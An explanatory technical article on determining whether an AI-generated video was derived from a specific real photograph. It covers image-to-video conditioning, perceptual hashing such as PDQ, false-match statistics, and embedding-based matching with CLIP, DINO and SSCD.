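# Detecting whether a generated video was derived from a specific real photograph

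## How a photograph becomes a video and what "derived from" means

An image-to-video (I2V) model takes a still image, usually with a text prompt, and generates a short video from it. The still can be a drawing, a product shot, the output of another generator, or a real photo of a real person. If it is a photo of a real person, that person, the photo's owner, an investigator or a platform may later need to show which photo was used. They would have to establish *derivation*, meaning that a particular photo was an input to the generation of a particular video. The *source photograph* is the photo that was used, or that someone alleges was used.

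Ars Technica's *Women sue the men who used their Instagram feeds* (2026) reports on women who might need to trace a video to a photograph. They are suing men whom they accuse of using their Instagram feeds to create AI porn influencers. One plaintiff, whom the lawsuit calls MG, occasionally posted pictures of herself getting matcha, sitting by the pool with friends or going to Pilates. A feed can hold hundreds of pictures, so recognising MG in a video is not enough to tell which picture it came from, or whether it came from any single one.

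In a milder, invented example, a woman comes across a five-second clip of herself at a café table, putting down a cup, turning her head and smiling. As far as she knows, nobody ever filmed this, but she recognizes the table, the green jacket and the sign half cut off by the edge of the frame from a photo she posted two summers ago. She believes that someone fed that photo to a generator. Whether she can show it depends a good deal on what the generator did with the photo.

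### What the model does with the photo

Most I2V models are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step until a clean video remains. Wang, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Image-to-Video Diffusion*, describe the task as sampling from a distribution p(V | I, τ, c), where V is the video, I the input image, τ an optional text prompt, and c any further controls, such as a motion path, a speech recording or a camera move. The photo narrows the range of possible videos but doesn't determine a single one, so two runs on the same photo with different starting noise give different clips. If the woman reruns her photo through the suspected model, she may get a similar clip, but she is very unlikely to get the same one unless she also has the original prompt, settings and noise.

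The model first compresses the photo with an encoder network, which turns it into a *latent code*, a much smaller grid of numbers. A decoder network later turns latent codes back into pixels. In LTX-Video, an open model from the company Lightricks, each square of 32 by 32 pixels in the photo becomes one token (the unit that the main network works on) of 128 numbers (HaCohen, Chiprut et al., *LTX-Video*, 2025). Such a square holds 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 colour values, so the photo shrinks 24-fold. In later frames, each token also spans eight frames, so the compression is 192-fold. Some of the finest detail, such as single hairs or the weave of a jacket in a portrait, is lost at these rates, and the decoder has to generate it afresh. Even the opening frame of the café clip is therefore a reconstruction of the photo, and a pixel-by-pixel comparison with the original would fail.

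The next stage is denoising. At noise level t, a token holds the mixture (1 − t)·z₀ + t·ε, where z₀ is the clean code and ε is random noise, so it is clean at t = 0 and pure noise at t = 1. An ordinary text-to-video model lowers t for all tokens together, but LTX-Video gives each token its own t. The photo's tokens start with t at or close to zero, which marks them as already clean, and all the others start as pure noise. A 121-frame clip at 768 by 512 pixels has 6,144 tokens, of which 384 are clean tokens from the photo. The network then removes noise over a few dozen steps. At each step it applies *attention*, in which every token takes in information from the others in weighted amounts, and this spreads the photo's content into the frames being generated. The network learned to use the clean tokens because, in training, the developers sometimes left the first frame of a real video nearly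 noise-free and had the network restore the rest.

*Open-Sora 2.0* (Open-Sora Team, 2026) feeds the photo in differently. The previous version replaced the noisy code with the clean one, which left different parts of the input at inconsistent noise levels. In version 2.0 the noisy video keeps its k channels (numbers per position), the encoded photo adds k more, and a mask indicating the type of task adds one, so the input grows from k channels to 2k + 1. Without a photo, the extra channels hold zeros and the model generates video from text alone. At each denoising step the software also compares the network's predictions with and without the photo and amplifies the difference by a set factor, the *image guidance*. The default is low, at 3 compared with 7.5 for the text, because large values make the whole video static.

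Both designs are cases of *first-frame conditioning*: the photo serves as the opening frame, and the model continues from it. Some models enforce this more strictly by overwriting the first frame with the encoded photo after every denoising step. In *reference conditioning*, the photo only guides the appearance of a person or object, and the model generates a new scene. The type of conditioning therefore affects which parts of the photo remain in the video. With first-frame conditioning, the clip opens in the café, with the cup and the sign in their places. Reference conditioning could turn the same photo into a clip of the same woman on a ferry in a raincoat, with nothing left of the café.

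LTX-Video accepts a clean image at any point in the video, so a user can make the photo the last frame or a middle one and have the model generate the frames before it. A test that checks only the first frame would miss such a clip.

### What carries over and what the model makes up

*I2V-DETACH* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper on protecting photos against animation, measured how closely generated frames follow an unprotected photo. It ran 100 image-and-prompt pairs, 80 of them showing people, through three open models. It then compared the source image with the generated frames using DINO, a neural network that assigns each image an *embedding*, a list of numbers that is similar for images with similar content. On this measure, where identical images would score 100, the frames averaged about 89 for CogVideoX, 87 for Open-Sora 1.2 and 81 for LTX-Video. These scores are high for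 clips in which things are supposed to move, but they don't show whether a video can be traced to one specific photo, since a second picture of the same person in the same café might score nearly as well.

*Rebalancing Reference Frame Dominance to Improve Motion in Image-to-Video Models* (2026) partly explains the scores. It compares 50 videos from a text-to-video model with videos that the I2V version of that model made from the same prompts and the first frames of the originals. Because each pair shared a prompt and opening frame, any difference had to come from the image conditioning. In the I2V version, later frames attended far more to the first frame, especially in the early denoising steps, which largely settle the clip's motion. Strengthening this attention made the videos more static. Weakening it restored motion, raising the score on a standard measure of movement from 30.9 to 52.9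 for CogVideoX-5B and from 51.7 to 64.8 for Wan 2.2, a larger model, with little change in picture quality.

A model that keeps returning to the first frame leaves a lot of the photo in the video, which makes the clip easier to trace. But developers regard the resulting stiffness as a defect and have started to remove it. A test that does well on today's rather static clips could do worse on clips with more motion, at least in frames far from the photo.

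Fidelity to the photo also declines as the clip goes on. The Open-Sora developers found that frames toward the end need stronger image guidance than early ones to stay coherent, so they raise it frame by frame. Companies that animate pictures of hotels, houses and goods for sale have a commercial interest in fidelity, and *HALLELUAI* (2026), which describes one such production system, calls for robust mechanisms to guarantee "strict fidelity to the source image". This suggests that the models don't reliably achieve it on their own.

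We would therefore expect the café clip to keep the photo's framing, the position of the table, the cut of the jacket, the light from the window and the visible half of the sign. These are all in the latent code, and they need not change when she moves. The model has to fill in whatever the photo didn't show, using patterns from its training videos. The photo gives it no information about the far side of her face when she turns, or about her teeth if her lips were closed. If the camera drifts sideways, the model must also complete the sign, and it may well get the letters wrong.

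Her friends may be right that the smile in the video is not hers, but that doesn't count against derivation, because a video made from a photo without a smile is likely to get the smile wrong. Details in the photo that could easily have been different, such as a crumpled napkin or a passer-by caught mid-step, carry more weight.

### Derivation and its near misses

Whether a video was derived from a photo depends on how the video was made, but every test that compares pictures measures how much they look alike. Derivation and resemblance usually occur together. The hard cases are when a video resembles a photo it did not come from, or hardly resembles the photo it did come from. The ferry clip is an example of the second.

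Another photo of the same person is the most common near miss and often the easiest to rule out. If the real source was a picture from a birthday party, the clip will show the party. Face recognition can't settle the question because it would match the woman to both pictures. With reference conditioning, however, a dozen portraits of her could have produced the ferry clip about equally well, and the video may not contain enough information to tell them apart.

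Another shot from the same session is much harder to exclude as the source. Suppose her friend took four pictures at the café within three seconds and she posted two of them. The table, jacket, sign and light are the same in all four, and the pictures differ only in a slight tilt of the head, a finger, a strand of hair. Some of these details are so small that the encoder discards them and the decoder generates new ones. An investigator who has the other shots can use them as control photographs, known not to be the source but as close to it as possible, and test whether the alleged source fits the video better. If the shots came from different people's phones, which one was the source may matter legally, because the pictures may have different owners.

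A text-to-video lookalike has no source photograph. The model generates it from a written description, such as "a woman in a green jacket at a café table". The face is unlikely to match a particular private person by chance, but it might match a celebrity, whose pictures may be plentiful in the training data. When a user gives Open-Sora 2.0 only text, it by default generates a still with an image model, FLUX, and then animates the still. The resulting video does start from one particular image and would look like first-frame conditioning in any analysis, but that image is not a real photograph.

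The file on the woman's phone, the smaller version that Instagram shows, and a stranger's screenshot are different files of the same picture. It makes sense to count a clip made from any of them as derived from her photo, since she wants to know whether someone used her picture to make it. Comparing the content of the clip and the photo will rarely show which copy was used. If her complaint is that someone took the picture from her private account, she needs other evidence, such as access logs.

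It is less clear what a video was derived from when the photo was edited first. *Shameless Scammers Are Cashing in by Posting Fake, AI-Altered Paparazzi Shots* (Dupré, 2026) describes pictures, posted by an X account on 9 November 2026, in which the singer Miley Cyrus appeared several sizes larger than before. A reverse-image search led to the original, a paparazzi photo of the writer and actress Lena Dunham, whose face somebody had replaced with Cyrus's. If someone animated one of these stills, the video would show Cyrus, but searching photos of her would not turn up the source. The generator's input would be the doctored picture, which was itself made from the photo of Dunham. The accurate claim would be that the video came from an edited version of the photo. Leaving out "edited version" invites an easy rebuttal, because the opening frame and the photo visibly differ.

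Someone can also fine-tune a model on dozens of photos of one person until it reproduces that person on demand. Each photo then contributes a little, and none is the opening frame. The allegation about MG's whole feed fits both this method and a series of clips that each began as one post. "Made from her photos" covers both cases, but "derived from this photo" covers only clips that began as that photo.

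### Three questions that people run together

Whether a video was generated, which model generated it, and which photo was used as the input are separate questions, with separate methods and error rates. Someone who finds such a video tends to ask whether it is fake and expects the answer to cover the other two questions.

The check for whether a video is generated has to come early, because genuine footage can match a photo extremely well. If a friend did film the woman at the café that afternoon, the real video will show the same table, sign and light as her photo, and every comparison will find a strong match. Automatic detectors are unreliable for this check. At the start of December 2026, pictures of Donald Trump apparently kissing a blonde woman on a golf course circulated on social media. ZeroGPT, a detector that ranks high in Google's results, rated them "93% real", and a second detector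 agreed. *That's Not Natalie Harp With President Trump. But Is It AI?* (Novak, 2026) reports that a check at SynthID.com then found a watermark, an invisible signal that a detector can read, which pointed to OpenAI's tools. Those pictures were also stills, and video detectors can make the opposite error. The system in *Retrieval-Driven Training-Free AI-Generated Video Attribution* (Cheng, Han and colleagues, 2026) reached an average accuracy of 91.0%, but it correctly identified only 55.3% and 67.8% of the videos in two collections of real footage and classified the rest as generated.

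Research on identifying which model made a video has moved quickly. *SAGA*, by Kundu, Mohanty and colleagues, classifies videos at five levels, from real or synthetic down to the exact generator. It identified the generator correctly about 95% of the time with source labels for only 0.5% of its training data. Cheng and colleagues avoid training by comparing a video with stored samples from each generator and picking the closest match. The top match was correct in 84.6% of cases with 100 samples per source, and in 32.8% with one. SAGA can also separate image-to-video output from text-to-video output, which helps a little with derivation because it suggests that the generator started from a still image. It doesn't identify which image, or whether the image was a photograph.

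A video file sometimes carries a signed record under the C2PA standard (Content Credentials) that lists the source photo as an ingredient. If the photo's owner marked the picture in advance, a trace of the mark may remain in the video. If neither is available, someone has to measure how similar the video and the photo are.

### Terms for matching

The woman in the café has one video and one photo, and she wants to know whether the video was made from the photo. This is a *one-to-one check*. A platform or an investigator often has a video but no particular photo in mind, and compares the video with a whole collection to look for a match. This is a *one-to-many search*. Cheng and colleagues' method of finding the generator is also a one-to-many search. It computes an embedding for the unknown video and ranks the stored videos by *cosine similarity*, which measures how closely two embeddings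 point in the same direction.

A search always has a closest result, even if the true source is not in the collection. So the system needs a *match threshold*, the similarity (or, for some methods, the distance) at which it declares a match. Making the threshold stricter reduces matches to unrelated photos but causes the system to miss more true sources. The *false-match rate* is the share of comparisons between unrelated items that the system declares a match.

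The same false-match rate has very different consequences in a one-to-one check and in a search. At a rate of one in a million, a check against one unrelated photo has a one-in-a-million chance of a false match. A search through a million unrelated photos produces one false match on average, and if the comparisons are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000, or about 63%. Comparing each photo with many frames of the video adds further chances of a false match, although neighbouring frames are too alike to count as separate tries.

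Testers usually estimate the false-match rate on random pairs of unrelated images, such as a beach and a birthday cake. The other three shots from the café are not unrelated in that sense, so this rate gives almost no indication of how often a system would mistake one of them for the source. That mistake matters most for the woman's one-to-one check.

An uploader who knows that a check is coming may also try to cause errors. *Evasion* means altering the content so that the system misses a true match, for instance by changing the video until its frames no longer resemble the photo closely enough. A *collision* is a false match between two images that look different to a person. The term comes from systems that use a perceptual hash, a short code computed from an image so that similar-looking images get similar codes. Since the code is far shorter than the image, some dissimilar images must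 share one. Collisions can happen by chance, but someone can also construct one to make an unrelated video appear to come from a particular photo.

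## Comparing the video's frames with the photograph by perceptual hash

The woman from the café can use a perceptual hash for a quick first comparison. She, or someone helping her, extracts frames from the clip, trims away black bars and captions, computes the hash of each frame, and counts the bits that differ from the hash of her photo. This count is the *Hamming distance*. If the smallest distance over all the frames is at or below the match threshold, the clip and the photo match. An ordinary file hash such as MD5 would be useless here, because changing one bit of a file changes the whole hash, and even the clip's opening frame is only a reconstruction of the photo.

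Several perceptual hashes would work for this comparison. The best documented one that anyone may use is PDQ, which Facebook (now Meta) released as open source in August 2019. Facebook's *Open-Sourcing Photo- and Video-Matching Technology to Make the Internet Safer* (2019) credits an older algorithm, pHash, as the inspiration for PDQ.

### How PDQ works

PDQ first discards colour by replacing each pixel's red, green and blue values with a single brightness value, 0.299R + 0.587G + 0.114B. The weights appear in *pdq hasher.go*, a port of the algorithm to the Go programming language. A green jacket and a red one of equal brightness therefore get the same value.

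PDQ then shrinks the picture to a 64 by 64 grid, where each cell holds a weighted average of the brightness in its part of the picture. In a photo of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, each cell covers a block of 16 by 16 pixels. The grid is always square, so PDQ squeezes wide and tall pictures to fit.

The next step is a *discrete cosine transform*, which rewrites the grid as a sum of wave patterns. If f(x, y) is the brightness of the cell in column x and row y, the strength of the pattern with u half-waves across the picture and v half-waves down it is

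F(u, v) = (2/64) · Σ f(x, y) · cos(π(2x + 1)u / 128) · cos(π(2y + 1)v / 128),

where the sum runs over all 4,096 cells. Patterns with low u and v describe broad changes, such as a bright window on the left and a dark wall on the right, and patterns with high u and v describe texture. PDQ keeps only a block of 16 by 16 low-frequency strengths, which makes 256 numbers. It finds their median and writes a 1 for each number above it and a 0 for each of the others.

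The finest patterns PDQ keeps have about 16 half-waves across the picture, so anything much narrower than a sixteenth of the picture's width hardly affects the hash. PDQ therefore copes well with recompression and resizing, which mostly disturb fine detail. But the crumpled napkin and the strand of hair, which would be the best evidence that the video came from one particular photo, also barely affect the hash.

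Meta leaves the choice of threshold to whoever runs the system. Its technical description, quoted in pkg.go.dev's *gopdq* (2026), reports good results with "30, 20, or less", and its README, quoted in pkg.go.dev's *PDQ* (2026), recommends 31 or less. Thresholds of 30 and 31 are nearly the same because the distance between two normal PDQ hashes is even. Each has 128 ones and 128 zeros, so there are as many places where only the first hash has a 1 as places where only the second does. Distances can be odd only for very poor images in which many of the 256 numbers tie.

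### PhotoDNA and NeuralHash

Microsoft released PhotoDNA in 2009, and police and platforms have used it mainly to find known images of child abuse. *Robustness of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms to Hash-Evasion and Hash-Inversion Attacks* (Madden, Bhavsar and colleagues, 2024) reports that more than 70 companies use it. According to slides published by USENIX, a computing association, PhotoDNA normalises the picture, measures how sharply the brightness changes from point to point, divides the picture into regions and joins the regional values into one 1,152-bit code. The woman could not run it herself because Microsoft requires a licence agreement, which largely limits PhotoDNA to organisations that deal with child abuse material. *PDQ & TMK + PDQF* (Dalins, Wilson and Boudry, 2019), a test of Facebook's algorithms for the Australian Federal Police, describes this restriction and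 notes that Microsoft charges nothing for PhotoDNA.

Apple's NeuralHash, from 2021, has only 96 bits. It uses a neural network, trained to give edited copies of a picture nearly the same embedding, to turn each picture into an embedding of 128 numbers. The software then multiplies the embedding by a fixed table of random numbers with 96 rows. Each row defines a plane through the space of embeddings, and the matching bit records which side of the plane the embedding falls on. Two embeddings separated by an angle θ fall on opposite sides of a random plane with probability θ/π, so the share of differing bits estimates the angle. If 6 of the 96 bits differ, the estimated angle is about 11 degrees.

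NeuralHash is therefore similar to the learned embeddings that other systems compare directly, but with most of the precision rounded away. *Provenance Detection for AI-Generated Images* (2025) does something similar with DINOv2, a successor to the DINO network, and declares a match when the number of equal bits exceeds a threshold.

### Preparing the frames and the photo

McKeown and Buchanan (2023), in *Hamming distributions of popular perceptual hashing techniques*, edited 250,000 Flickr photos in seven ways and compared each edited copy's hash with the original's. The table gives the average share of bits that differed for six of the edits. The hashes of unrelated photos differ in about half of their bits, and PDQ's threshold of 31 bits is 12.1% of its hash.

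| Edit | PDQ (256 bits) | pHash (64 bits) | NeuralHash (96 bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy JPEG compression | 0.9% | 0.5% | 0.8% |
| Reduction to a 96-pixel thumbnail | 7.2% | 2.5% | 8.1% |
| Small watermark in a corner | 10.3% | 12.3% | 5.5% |
| 5% cut from each side | 32.6% | 16.9% | 6.1% |
| Black border of 30 pixels | 39.5% | 26.6% | 7.6% |
| Mirroring | 49.8% | 49.0% | 28.2% |

PDQ recognises little other than faithful copies of the whole picture, so most of the effort in using it is making sure that the frame and the photo show the same area.

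The investigator first compares the photo with the video's opening frames, which are closest to it if the video was made with first-frame conditioning. The investigator then checks frames at regular intervals, and the last frame in case the user placed the photo at the end. For a single clip, it is practical to hash every frame. PDQ took around 0.08 seconds per image on the laptop that Dalins and colleagues used in 2019, so a five-second clip of 120 frames would take about ten seconds. Only a platform that checks every upload has to limit the number of frames.

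Videos on social media often have added black bars above and below, a caption, or an app's logo. A border increases the hash distance between a picture and its original, as the table shows, and reduces the distance between unrelated pictures that share it. In McKeown and Buchanan's comparisons of random pairs, a border reduced the average pHash distance from 49.0% to 42.8%, and the PDQ distance from 50.0% to 47.9%. A border left in place can therefore cause a missed match or contribute to a false one. Captions and logos are harder to handle because nobody can recover the parts of the picture they cover. The investigator can cut the affected strip out of both the frame and the photo, or accept a larger distance. When Dalins and colleagues put an opaque police logo, a quarter as long as the picture's shorter side, in the corner of each test image, just over half of the images ended up more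 than 30 bits from their originals.

Differences in aspect ratio cause trouble more often. Suppose the café photo was taken on a phone at the usual 4:3 and the generator makes 768 by 512 pixel videos, which are 3:2. If the software crops the photo to fill the frame, it removes 11% of the height. Dalins and colleagues found that cropping less than 5% of a picture pushed the PDQ distance past 30 bits, and that cropping about 20% brought it close to the distance between unrelated pictures. So even a perfectly faithful opening frame would probably fail to match the uncropped photo.

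The remedy is to crop the photo to the clip's proportions at the top, centre, bottom and some positions in between, and to hash each crop. If the camera moves closer during the clip, matching the later frames will also require tighter crops of the photo. If the software squeezed the photo into the frame without cropping it, no adjustment is needed, because PDQ squeezes every image into a square.

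Mirroring is common in reposted videos, and viewers can still easily recognize a mirrored picture, but its PDQ hash is as far from the original's as an unrelated picture's would be. Reversing a picture from left to right changes the sign of the cosine transform's coefficient for every pattern with an odd number of half-waves across, and leaves the other coefficients alone. Because the median coefficient is usually near zero, about half of the 256 bits flip. These sign changes are predictable, so the Python version of PDQ on PyPI can return the hashes of all eight flips and quarter-turns of a picture in one pass.

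With 120 frames, 15 crops and two orientations, the investigator computes 3,600 distances and reports the smallest. The false-match rate for a single comparison does not apply to this smallest distance, so the investigator has to estimate the rate by running the whole procedure on photos that cannot be the source.

### Hashes for whole videos

Two algorithms extend PDQ to video. According to Meta, vPDQ hashes individual frames and matches videos by how many similar frames they share. TMK+PDQF, which Facebook developed with academics at the University of Modena and Reggio Emilia, resamples each video to 15 frames per second and computes PDQ's 256 numbers for every frame without rounding them to bits. It then averages these numbers over time, once without weights and once with weights that preserve information about timing. It first compares the unweighted averages, which take up one kilobyte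 per video, by cosine similarity. If they score at least 0.7, it compares the weighted averages, which take up 256 kilobytes per video and must also score at least 0.7.

Neither vPDQ nor TMK+PDQF is much help in testing a clip against a still. With a photo in place of the second video, vPDQ reduces to the frame-by-frame comparison already described, and the timing information in TMK+PDQF has no counterpart in a still. Once someone has traced a clip to a photo, however, a video hash can find other copies of the clip, so nobody has to repeat the analysis for each repost. In a test on 3,366 videos from police investigations, TMK+PDQF recognised copies with a lower bitrate, a smaller size or another format, but adding a five-second title screen at the start reduced its performance dramatically.

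### The odds of a chance match

Suppose that each bit in the hashes of two unrelated pictures agreed or differed like the toss of a fair coin. The distance between the hashes would average 128 bits with a standard deviation of 8, and the probability that it came out at 31 or less would be

P = [C(256, 0) + C(256, 1) + … + C(256, 31)] / 2^256 ≈ 2^−123,

where C(256, k) is the number of ways to choose which k bits differ. This is about one in 10^37. Even if all 3,600 tries in the procedure above counted separately, the probability would rise only to about 2^−111, and nobody would ever see a chance match.

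On average, the PDQ hashes of two randomly chosen photographs differ about as much as random bits would, but the closest pair can be far closer than chance predicts. McKeown and Buchanan measured about 50 million random pairs from a million Flickr photos. The average distance was 50.00% of the bits, with a standard deviation of 3.21%, compared with 3.13% for random bits. Among 50 million pairs of random hashes, the closest should be about 84 bits apart, but the closest pair of photos was 10 bits apart, well inside the threshold for a match.

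That pair may have been two versions of one picture, since only bit-identical duplicates had been removed beforehand. The same test also compared 12.5 million random pairs of edited photos for each edit. The closest pair for each edit was between 52 and 76 bits apart, whereas it would be about 86 bits apart if the hash bits behaved like coin tosses. So a false match at 31 bits between two randomly chosen Flickr photos is very rare, but 2^−123 is not a valid estimate of how rare.

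The calculation fails because the bits depend on one another. Pictures share layouts, such as sky above and ground below, or a head and shoulders in front of a plain wall. *MONET* (2026), which describes a very large collection of images for training generators, used pHash to remove more than 21 million duplicates and in the process found groups of unrelated pictures whose hashes differed by only one bit out of 64. One group consisted of small objects on a uniform background, including a bee, a motocross rider and a coffee mug. Another had a pill icon, a shoe and an SD card, each centred on white. If the bits were independent coin tosses, two 64-bit hashes would come that close about once in 2^58 tries.

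PDQ's hash is four times as long, and the algorithm also gives each picture a quality score, which lets users discard pictures with too little detail. These features reduce the problem but don't remove its cause. Dalins and colleagues found that some PDQ bits were 1 more often than others, especially within a single collection, and suspected that recurring compositions, such as those of passport photos, were responsible. The pictures people give to image-to-video models often have a recurring composition too, with one person in the middle and a blurred background.

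The false-match rate therefore has to be measured on pictures like the ones in dispute. For the café clip, this would mean running the full procedure against many photos of other people at other café tables. If n independent comparisons produce no false match, the rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at the usual 95% confidence level. Supporting a claim of one in a million thus takes about three million independent comparisons without a false match.

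*Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (2026) reports a harder test than random pairs, comparing registered product photos with 1,000 other photographs of the same products. At a threshold that allowed about 1% false matches on pictures with no registered counterpart, PDQ and pHash almost never matched the other photograph to the registered one. This suggests that they could distinguish the photograph of the woman from one taken from a different angle. It is much weaker evidence that they could distinguish it from the other three shots from the café, because four shots taken within three seconds hardly differ in their coarse pattern of light and dark, whereas two catalogue pictures of a shoe can differ a great deal. Shrinking a photo to a 96-pixel thumbnail changes its PDQ hash by 18 bits on average. A slight tilt of the head may well change it by less, in which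 case all four shots would match the clip.

### How the match weakens as the picture moves

All of this applies to a frame that shows the photo more or less as it was. After the opening, the woman puts down the cup and turns her head, and the frame's hash moves away from the photo's. The best available figures for how far come from *Flow of Truth* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method for recovering a source photo from a video using a pattern embedded in the photo beforehand. As a baseline for the recovered pictures, *Flow of Truth* also scores the generated frames as the model produced them.

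The test set had 204 pairs of an image and a prompt. Fifty were faces, 35 were landscapes with a moving camera, 19 were animals, and 100 showed one or more people doing something. Four generators, CogVideoX, Wan 2.2, Kling 2.1 and Dreamina S2.0, animated every pair, producing 816 videos and 69,360 frames. The average pHash similarity between frame and photo fell as things moved farther from their place in the photo. It was 0.93 for movement of less than 10 pixels, 0.85 for 10 to 40 pixels, and 0.80 above 40.

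The paper doesn't define its pHash score or give the hash length, so it is unclear how many bits these scores represent. The score is most likely the share of equal bits. If so, 256-bit hashes of the frames and the photo would differ by about 17 bits in the slowest group, 39 in the middle one and 50 in the fastest, and only the slowest group would fall within a threshold of 31 bits.

This conversion is only an illustration, and PDQ could do better or worse. The paper counts only the parts of a frame that could be aligned with the photo, leaving out whatever the model covered up or invented, whereas a hash covers the entire frame. PDQ is also more sensitive than pHash to shifts in the picture. Cutting 5% from each side changed a third of PDQ's bits but only a sixth of pHash's, so a panning camera would probably hurt PDQ more than these scores suggest. But the scores are averages, while the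 procedure keeps the smallest distance in the clip, and the best frame will usually be much closer to the photo than the average one.

The scores for whole videos are another reason for caution. With all frames included, the generated videos averaged 0.77, which on the same reading would be 60 bits out of 256. The score rose to 0.81 after Chen and colleagues dropped the first 90% of the frames, although it should have fallen if clips drift away from the photo. A plausible explanation is that late frames contain fewer parts that can be aligned, and that these are the parts that changed least. The numbers are reasonable evidence that similarity falls with motion, but poor evidence of how similar a complete late frame is to the photo.

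As generated videos become less stiff, a perceptual hash will match the photograph for a shorter part of each clip. The test therefore depends heavily on having the opening of the clip, which an uploader can cut off in seconds.

### What a match shows, and what a miss shows

A PDQ distance of a few bits between the photo and the opening frame shows that the two have the same coarse arrangement of light and dark. If the composition isn't so plain that it collides easily, and nobody constructed the match on purpose, the match is unlikely to be a coincidence. But the two could also match if the video was made from another shot in the same burst, or if it is real footage of the moment. They would also match if the photo were really a still from the video, because Hamming distance is symmetric and doesn't show which picture came first.

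Suppose, for illustration, that the procedure finds a match for 60 of every 100 photos that were the source of a clip, and for one in a million unrelated photos. A match is then 600,000 times as likely if the café photo is the source as if it is unrelated. A miss is 0.4 times as likely, so starting from even odds, it still leaves about a 29% probability that the clip was derived from the photo. If the next shot in the burst would match 58 times in 100, a match is only 60/58 times as likely for the true source as for that shot, so it barely helps tell them apart.

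The figure of 60 in 100 is a guess, and the real figure depends on the kind of clip. It would be high for a nearly static clip that kept the whole photo and still has its first frame. It would be lower if the generator cropped the photo in a way the investigator didn't try, if the camera moved immediately, or if somebody edited the photo before animating it.

With reference conditioning it would be close to zero. Chowdhury and Tonmoy (2026), in *Copyright Leakage Detection in AI Generated Videos*, built 250 test videos by having an image model redraw pictures of well-known characters and then animating the results. They argue that the character, costume and palette survive this process but the pixels do not, so a detector has to match what a picture shows. The same applies to the ferry clip, whose frames would be about as far from the café photo in PDQ distance as strangers' holiday photos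 are from each other.

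## Comparing by learned embeddings and checking against control photographs

A perceptual hash records where a picture is light and dark, so it stops matching once a person in the frame turns their head or the camera moves. An embedding can still match such a frame because the neural network that produces it has learned to give a picture nearly the same numbers after certain changes. Networks differ widely in which changes have little effect on their output, so an investigator who picks the wrong one may measure whether two pictures show the same kind of scene rather than whether the video came from a particular photo.

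### What counts as the same picture

OpenAI trained CLIP, released in 2021, to place each picture's embedding closer to its own caption's embedding than to those of other captions, so two pictures that could share a caption end up close together. If the photo shows a woman in a green jacket at a café table, a stock picture of a similar scene may therefore score nearly as high against the video as the photo itself.

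DINO learned without captions. Its developers cut several crops from each picture and trained one copy of the network to predict, from a small crop, a second copy's output for a large crop. DINO's embeddings depend more on shapes, textures and layout than CLIP's do, so they would distinguish the café photo from most stock pictures. But this method did not directly train it to distinguish two different photos of the same café.

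Copy-detection networks use a stricter definition of a match. Pizzi, Dutta Roy and colleagues (2022), in *A Self-Supervised Descriptor for Image Copy Detection*, built one called SSCD to help platforms recognise altered copies of pictures that moderators have already judged. They count two pictures as copies only if both "come from the same 2D image source". Looser definitions also accept neighbouring frames of a video, or photos of one object from several angles.

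At each training step, SSCD receives two altered versions of every picture in a batch. The alterations include crops, mirroring, colour changes, blur, rotation, added text and emoji, and JPEG compression. Training pulls the two versions of a picture together and pushes the other pictures in the batch away. An extra term in the training objective spreads the embeddings out further:

−(1/N) · Σ log dᵢ,

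where N is the number of embeddings and dᵢ is the distance from embedding i to the nearest one that belongs to a different picture. Because of the logarithm, the term pushes hard on pictures that lie almost on top of each other and hardly at all on distant ones. As Pizzi and colleagues gave it more weight, the network got worse at classifying what pictures showed and better at finding copies.

SSCD's definition of a copy excludes the other three shots from the café, but its training prepares it poorly to reject them. It learned to separate each picture from the others in its training batch, which would hardly ever include the next shot in a burst. The blur also made it less sensitive to fine detail, which is where the four shots differ. *MONET* removed pictures whose SSCD similarity to another was 0.75 or higher. This rule caught mirrored, cropped and recoloured copies that pHash had missed,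 but it also matched pictures that shared a template and had completely different data and titles. Two such pairs scored 0.91 and 0.92. The four café shots nearly share a template too, since they were taken within three seconds at one table.

For a frame with embedding a and a photo with embedding b, the cosine similarity is

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| · |b|),

which is 1 if the two point in exactly the same direction. The investigator computes it for every frame of the clip, keeps the highest value as the photo's score, and sorts the candidate photos by score. The scores of different networks are not comparable. SSCD has a second career in studies of whether image generators reproduce their training pictures, where researchers use it to look up the nearest training picture and then apply a threshold. Chen, Vice and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Memorization in Text-to-Image Diffusion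 via Region-Aware Prompt Augmentation*, replaced SSCD in that role with a combination of patch, CLIP and texture features, and the threshold that worked best for it was 0.938. Their system also flags pictures that copy only the style of a training picture, which would be a false match in a test of derivation.

### Tracing a frame among a million pictures

In *TIP-I2V*, Wang and Yang (2025) tested how well embeddings trace a generated frame to its source image. They collected 1.7 million requests that users of Pika, a commercial video generator, had typed in public Discord channels, along with the resulting three-second videos. They had no access to the pictures the users had uploaded, but Pika uses the upload as the opening frame, so they extracted that frame from each video. They then gave 100,000 of these images, with the users' text, to four other models.

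*TIP-I2V* tests the systems on 50,000 videos that the five models made from 10,000 source images. Each system takes one random frame from each video and searches for its source in a collection that holds the 10,000 images and a million other pictures. Another 40,000 queries are ordinary photos with no source to find. The systems are scored by *micro average precision*, which pools the matches for all queries into one list sorted by similarity. A score of 100 means that every true match ranks above every false one, so a single threshold could separate them.

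| Network | Pika | Stable Video Diffusion | Open-Sora | I2VGen-XL | CogVideoX-5B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 41.2 | 28.1 | 3.4 | 1.9 | 33.5 | 21.6 |
| DINOv2 | 73.1 | 63.4 | 25.6 | 25.0 | 66.4 | 50.7 |
| SSCD | 98.5 | 95.5 | 49.9 | 47.9 | 95.9 | 77.5 |
| Wang and Yang's network, tested on a generator left out of its training | 99.1 | 96.9 | 57.0 | 73.3 | 97.1 | 84.7 |
| The same, trained on all five generators | 99.1 | 97.0 | 61.5 | 90.3 | 97.6 | 89.1 |

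The three public networks rank in the order one would expect from their training. Differences between generators are as large as those between networks. SSCD scores almost perfectly on frames from three generators, but only about half as high on Open-Sora and I2VGen-XL.

SSCD's results across generators fit Wang and Yang's measure of how closely a video follows its input picture. That measure was above 0.93 for the three generators that SSCD handles well, and 0.77 and 0.79 for the other two. Movement, which weakens perceptual hash matches, fits the results much less well. Stable Video Diffusion scored 0.667 on their measure of movement, about twice Open-Sora's 0.326. Five generators are too few to prove that faithfulness explains the difference, but an investigator who knows which generator made a clip should find out how closely its videos follow their input pictures before reading much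 into a low score.

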